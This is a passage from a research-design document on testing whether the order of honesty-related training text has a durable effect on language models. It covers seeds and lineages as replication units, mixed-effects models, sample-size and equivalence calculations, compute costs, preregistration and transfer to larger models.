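The study uses ten lineages with two seeds in each, giving 20 sets of five runs. The researcher draws the seeds at random before any training and randomises which machine runs each copy and when. The copies start out identical, but without randomised machines and timing, software updates and faulty hardware could affect one order more than the other.

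The study should have a written rule for failed runs. For example, the researcher could repeat any crashed run with the same seed and keep every run that finishes. Dropping runs because of their results would reintroduce the kind of selection that made fertility treatment seem to prevent infant deaths in the sibling comparison by Westvik-Johari and colleagues.

Pairing runs within lineages can make an effect much easier to detect. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained the language model BERT with 25 seeds. They measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. After they trained each model further on text with the pronouns randomly swapped, the range was 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps heavily with the original.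 But comparing each model with its own earlier version showed an average drop of 0.16 (p = 0.001).

### Why runs are the unit of replication

Suppose a researcher trains one model in each order and tests each on 10,000 conversations of the same kind. One model admits failure in 53% of them and the other in 50%. If the gap between two such runs has a standard deviation of 4.5 points from chance alone, about half of all pairs will differ by 3 points or more even when order has no effect. Counting every conversation as an independent observation ignores this variation and gives a standard error of only 0.7 points, which makes the difference appear to be more than four standard errors. More conversations would measure these two models more precisely but wouldn't show whether another pair would differ in the same way.

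*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) applies this principle to checkpoints as well, counting a training run from one starting seed as the unit of replication and all checkpoints and branches of that run as repeated measurements. In one analysis in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 670 graded results came from only 52 independent units, so ignoring this grouping could make a standard error about 3.6 times too small. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually use for error bars.

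Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, provides a formula for deciding whether to add runs or test items. The study trained small game-playing agents, half of them with a memory, and compared the two kinds seed by seed. Adapted to conversations, the variance of the difference within one pair is

V = σ²_pair + σ²_pair×item / n_items + σ²_noise / (n_items × n_answers)

The first term is real variation in the difference from one pair to the next. The second is there because some pairs differ more on certain items, and the third is randomness in the answers. Adding items shrinks only the last two terms. In Reveron-Fonseca's data, detecting a 5-point difference in success took 43 pairs with one evaluation of each agent, and still took 36 pairs with three evaluations of each.

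The choice of measure can matter more. When Reveron-Fonseca scored each run only as learned or not learned, detecting a 10-point difference took 93 pairs instead of 11. Replaying the saved agents with different random choices changed that score for 8 of 30 runs. A study of training order should therefore analyse the percentage of failures each model admits rather than label each model "honest" or "dishonest".

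Test items still matter if the conclusion is meant to cover new situations. Sellam and colleagues also compared 25 models trained on the pronoun-swapped text from the start with 25 that got it only at the end. Bias was 0.064 lower in the first group, though those models had also seen far more of the swapped text. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when the researchers treated the 60 occupations in the test as the only ones of interest, but 0.132 when they treated them as a sample from a wider set.

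### The statistical model

The researcher first averages the answers of each model on each test. For lineage l, seed s, sequence q and test time t, the model is

Y_lsqt = m_qt + a_l + b_lq + c_ls + d_lsq + e_lsqt

The fixed part, m_qt, is the average score for each sequence after each amount of further training. The other terms are random draws. Some lineages are more honest than others whatever the sequence (a_l), and some respond more to a given sequence (b_lq). A seed can raise or lower all five runs in a set (c_ls), and each run has luck of its own (d_lsq) besides the error in each test (e_lsqt). In lme4, a widely used package for the programming language R, the formula is

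score ~ sequence * time + (1 | lineage) + (1 | lineage:sequence) + (1 | lineage:seed) + (1 | run)

Time is a categorical variable because forgetting may not be linear. Subtracting B-then-A from A-then-B within a set removes a_l and c_ls, which both orders share, but not b_lq, the tendency of some lineages to respond more to order than others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends including a term like b_lq when the treatment varies within groups. It also uses Satterthwaite's method, which makes the test more cautious when there are few groups.

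With two seeds per lineage, the study can measure chance variation directly. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of design choices in small language models, first estimated noise from a single run of each configuration by assuming that most of the choices had no effect. That estimate was 0.0102 on the paper's measure of prediction error, while repeated runs gave 0.0036.

Ten lineages are few for estimating how much lineages differ, but three would be far worse. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) fitted a similar statistical model to ratings by three language models and estimated the variance between those three at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

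The researcher can run the main test without the full model by averaging the two differences in each lineage and running an ordinary t-test on the ten averages. If the two analyses disagree, the t-test deserves more trust because it makes fewer assumptions.

### How many pairs the study needs

A sample-size calculation needs an estimate of how much the difference varies between pairs. One of the few available comes from Lu and colleagues. At their middle checkpoint, safety text gave 3.0 points more protection than web text, with a paired standard deviation of 4.5. They compared training content rather than training order, so this estimate is only a stand-in.

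With three pairs, the standard error is 4.5 / √3 = 2.6 points and t = 3.0 / 2.6, or about 1.2. The p-value is 0.37, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −8 to 14 points. Detecting a true effect of 3 points with 80% power at the 5% level requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4.5 / 3)² = 17.7

or 18 pairs. This uses the normal approximation, which treats the standard deviation as known. The t-test allows for estimating it and needs about 20.

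Failing to detect an effect does not show that order is unimportant. For that, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. If the true effect is zero, the number of pairs for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × (4.5 / 3)² = 19.3

or about 20.

| Aim, with 80% power | Normal approximation | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect that is really 3 points | 18 | 20 |
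| Show that an effect of zero is within 3 points of zero | 20 | 21 |
| Show that an effect of 1 point is within 3 points of zero | 32 | 33 |
| Show that an effect of 6 points is greater than 3 | 18 | 20 |
| Detect 3 points if the standard deviation is 9 | 71 | 73 |

Detecting an effect is easier than showing that it exceeds the 3-point threshold for durability. With 20 independent pairs and a standard deviation of 4.5, an average difference above 2.1 points would be significantly different from zero, but only one above 5.1 would be significantly greater than 3. An average below 1.3 would establish equivalence, and one between 1.3 and 2.1 would be inconclusive. Lu and colleagues found a 15-point gap in erosion when they swapped two blocks. If 4.5 is the right standard deviation, about four pairs would be enough to show that an effect that large exceeds 3 points.

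The splits in the contrast table are harder to measure. The part of the order effect that does not come from moving A is a difference between two differences. If those two differences vary independently, the standard deviation of this part is about 6.4 points, so 20 pairs can reliably detect only effects of 4.2 points or more.

### Why the true variation may be larger

This standard deviation is very imprecise because it was estimated from only three values. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 28 points, so the study could need anywhere from about 7 pairs to about 700. The researcher should therefore run the first five lineages as a pilot and have a colleague recalculate the sample size from the pilot's standard deviation alone, without revealing the average difference.

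The estimate may also leave out a source of variation, because Lu and colleagues' three runs of each kind shared one pretraining run. Branches of one run can be much more alike than separate runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model 90% of the way, then finished the training three times with different data. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across the three versions. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with different seeds, even when they saw the data in the same order.

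A paired comparison cancels differences in average score between lineages, but lineages may also respond differently to the same later training, and pairing does not cancel that. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on artificial statements about the locations of cities, changing only the seed. After identical fine-tuning on a new geometry task, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had finished pretraining with similar prediction error. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. The study measured a capability in a toy setting, but a disposition might depend on the lineage in the same way.

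Let τ be the standard deviation of the true order effect between lineages, and ω the remaining standard deviation between pairs within a lineage. With L lineages and S seeds in each, the standard error of the average is

√(τ² / L + ω² / (L × S))

The table compares four ways to divide 20 pairs, with ω at 4.5 points.

| Lineages × seeds | Standard error if all lineages respond alike (τ = 0) | Standard error if responses vary (τ = 4.5) |
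|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 × 5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 × 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 × 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A researcher who used only one lineage would calculate a standard error of 1.0 in either case, because the data would not show the variation between lineages. Using ten lineages with two seeds each would show it, but with some loss of precision. If τ is 4.5, this design can reliably detect only effects of about 5.5 points or more. Twenty lineages with one seed each would lower that threshold to about 4.2 points, so adding lineages is better than adding seeds when more lineages can be obtained.

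### What the study costs

Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so training a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The 40 runs in the two main orders take 2.4 × 10²⁰. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak speed, would finish them in roughly 170 hours.

| Stage | Runs | Tokens per run | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
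| A-then-B and B-then-A | 40 | 1 billion | 170 |
| The other three sequences | 60 | 1 billion | 250 |
| General text and post-training | 100 | about 0.2 billion | 80 |
| First 1 billion tokens of C | 100 | 1 billion | 420 |
| Next 9 billion tokens of C, main orders only | 40 | 9 billion | 1,500 |

The total is about 2,400 hours, roughly an eighth of what Tice and colleagues needed to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model. Most of those hours go toward finding out whether the effect lasts. With 1,000 conversations per test, the judge models would also have to grade 340,000 answers.

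These figures assume the lineages already exist. Training a new 1-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens takes about 210 hours, more than all 40 main runs together, and training ten would nearly double the study's compute time. Starting from the ten 410-million-parameter runs that van der Wal and colleagues collected would take less compute, because those runs include checkpoints from throughout training. At that size, the whole study would take about 1,000 hours. Two of the ten runs went wrong during pretraining, so the researcher should decide in advance whether to include them.

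### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before training starts, the researcher publishes a plan that lists the texts, checkpoints, seeds, learning rates, test items and rules for failed runs. The plan's one main result is the difference between A-then-B and B-then-A on test items unlike the training text, measured after 10 billion tokens of C. The other contrasts and test times are secondary, and the researcher corrects them for the number of tests.

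Reveron-Fonseca shows how such a plan can prevent an overstatement. The plan required agents with memory to beat one kind of agent without memory by at least 15 points. They won by only 3.3 points, so the paper reported the prediction as unsupported, even though the difference was statistically significant. The final test used a sealed set of maps that no agent had seen. The software opened the set only after the researcher had committed to an analysis, and would not reopen it for a different one. Researchers studying training order could seal their test items in the same way.

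Some analysis choices will remain debatable even with a good plan. The researcher can run every combination of them as a specification curve, which Rohrer and colleagues used to study birth order. Two judge models, two ways of asking (forced choice or free response), two scales (percentages or log-odds), two rules for failed pretraining runs and three prompt formats make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 analyses. The main result still comes from the analysis named in the plan, and the curve shows whether that result depends on the choice of analysis.

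The researcher then repeats all 48 analyses with randomly swapped order labels, as Rohrer and colleagues did with birth orders. The researcher should swap the labels of both pairs in a lineage together, because the pairs may respond to training order in a way particular to that lineage. Ten lineages allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With only three lineages, there would be eight arrangements, and the p-value could not fall below 0.25 however large the effect.

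### From results to conclusions

In the table, "large" means that the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 3 points or entirely below −3 points, and "negligible" means that the 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and 3 points.

| After post-training | After 10 billion tokens of C | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large, same direction | Order has a durable effect under this further training |
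| Large | Negligible | The effect of order was temporary |
| Negligible | Large | The effect of order was latent |
| Large | Large, opposite direction | The order that looked better at first became the worse one |
| Negligible | Negligible | Any effect of order was too small to matter at both times |
| Any | Different from zero, but not clearly above 3 points | Some effect remains, but the study has not shown that it is durable |
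| Any | Too imprecise to exclude either zero or 3 points | The study needs more lineages |

If the effect appears only on test items that resemble the training text, order has changed a narrow habit rather than a disposition. If the effect is large and positive in some lineages but large and negative in others, the average may be close to zero even though order matters a great deal. A developer would then have to test both orders on the model in question, because the average would not show which one to choose.

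The neutral and mixed sequences help the developer decide how to act on a durable effect. If moving A has the same effect whether the other block is B or N, the developer needs to think only about when to introduce the honesty text. If the effect depends on B, the two kinds of text interact, and the result may not carry over to a different B. If the mixed sequence does as well as the better of the two orders, mixing may be safer because the developer doesn't need to know which order is better.

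### Whether small models mislead

Developers care about models far larger than 1 billion parameters, and existing evidence gives some reason to doubt that results will transfer to them. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, for example, the early-start advantage on dilemmas was much greater in the larger models. By contrast, *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* predicts that order in general will have less influence as pretraining gets longer, because a heavily trained model already has structure that new material must compete with.

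Some effects of early training material appear to survive an increase in scale. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models on artificial sequences of symbols before any ordinary text. In models with 3 billion parameters, this raised average benchmark scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds. But the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 across the same seeds, and its direction changed between model sizes and data mixtures. A small study of the grammar test could have given the wrong direction for a larger model.

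Researchers often have to choose between training twenty pairs of small models and one pair of large ones. With only one large model trained in each order, they could not tell an effect of order from chance. Small models are more useful for ruling out a general claim than for establishing one. If order has a negligible effect at 1 billion parameters, it could still matter at 100 billion, but the result would contradict the claim that early material always has a lasting effect.

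The main obstacle to a larger test is the amount of text each block may need, not model size. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 40 main runs would take about 1,200 H100-hours before any further training. But the protection Lu and colleagues found faded when the safety text was a smaller share of all training, so the blocks may have to grow with the amount of earlier training. If each block were 1% of 4 trillion tokens, the same 40 runs would take about 93,000 H100-hours.

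A researcher could start with the 410-million-parameter lineages, then repeat the two main orders at 1 billion parameters with blocks of the same relative size. If the effect has the same direction at both sizes, the researcher can publish a prediction for a 7-billion-parameter model and test it with six pairs from separate lineages. Six pairs is the smallest number for which a two-sided label-swapping test can give a p-value below 0.05, and only if the effect goes in the same direction in all six.
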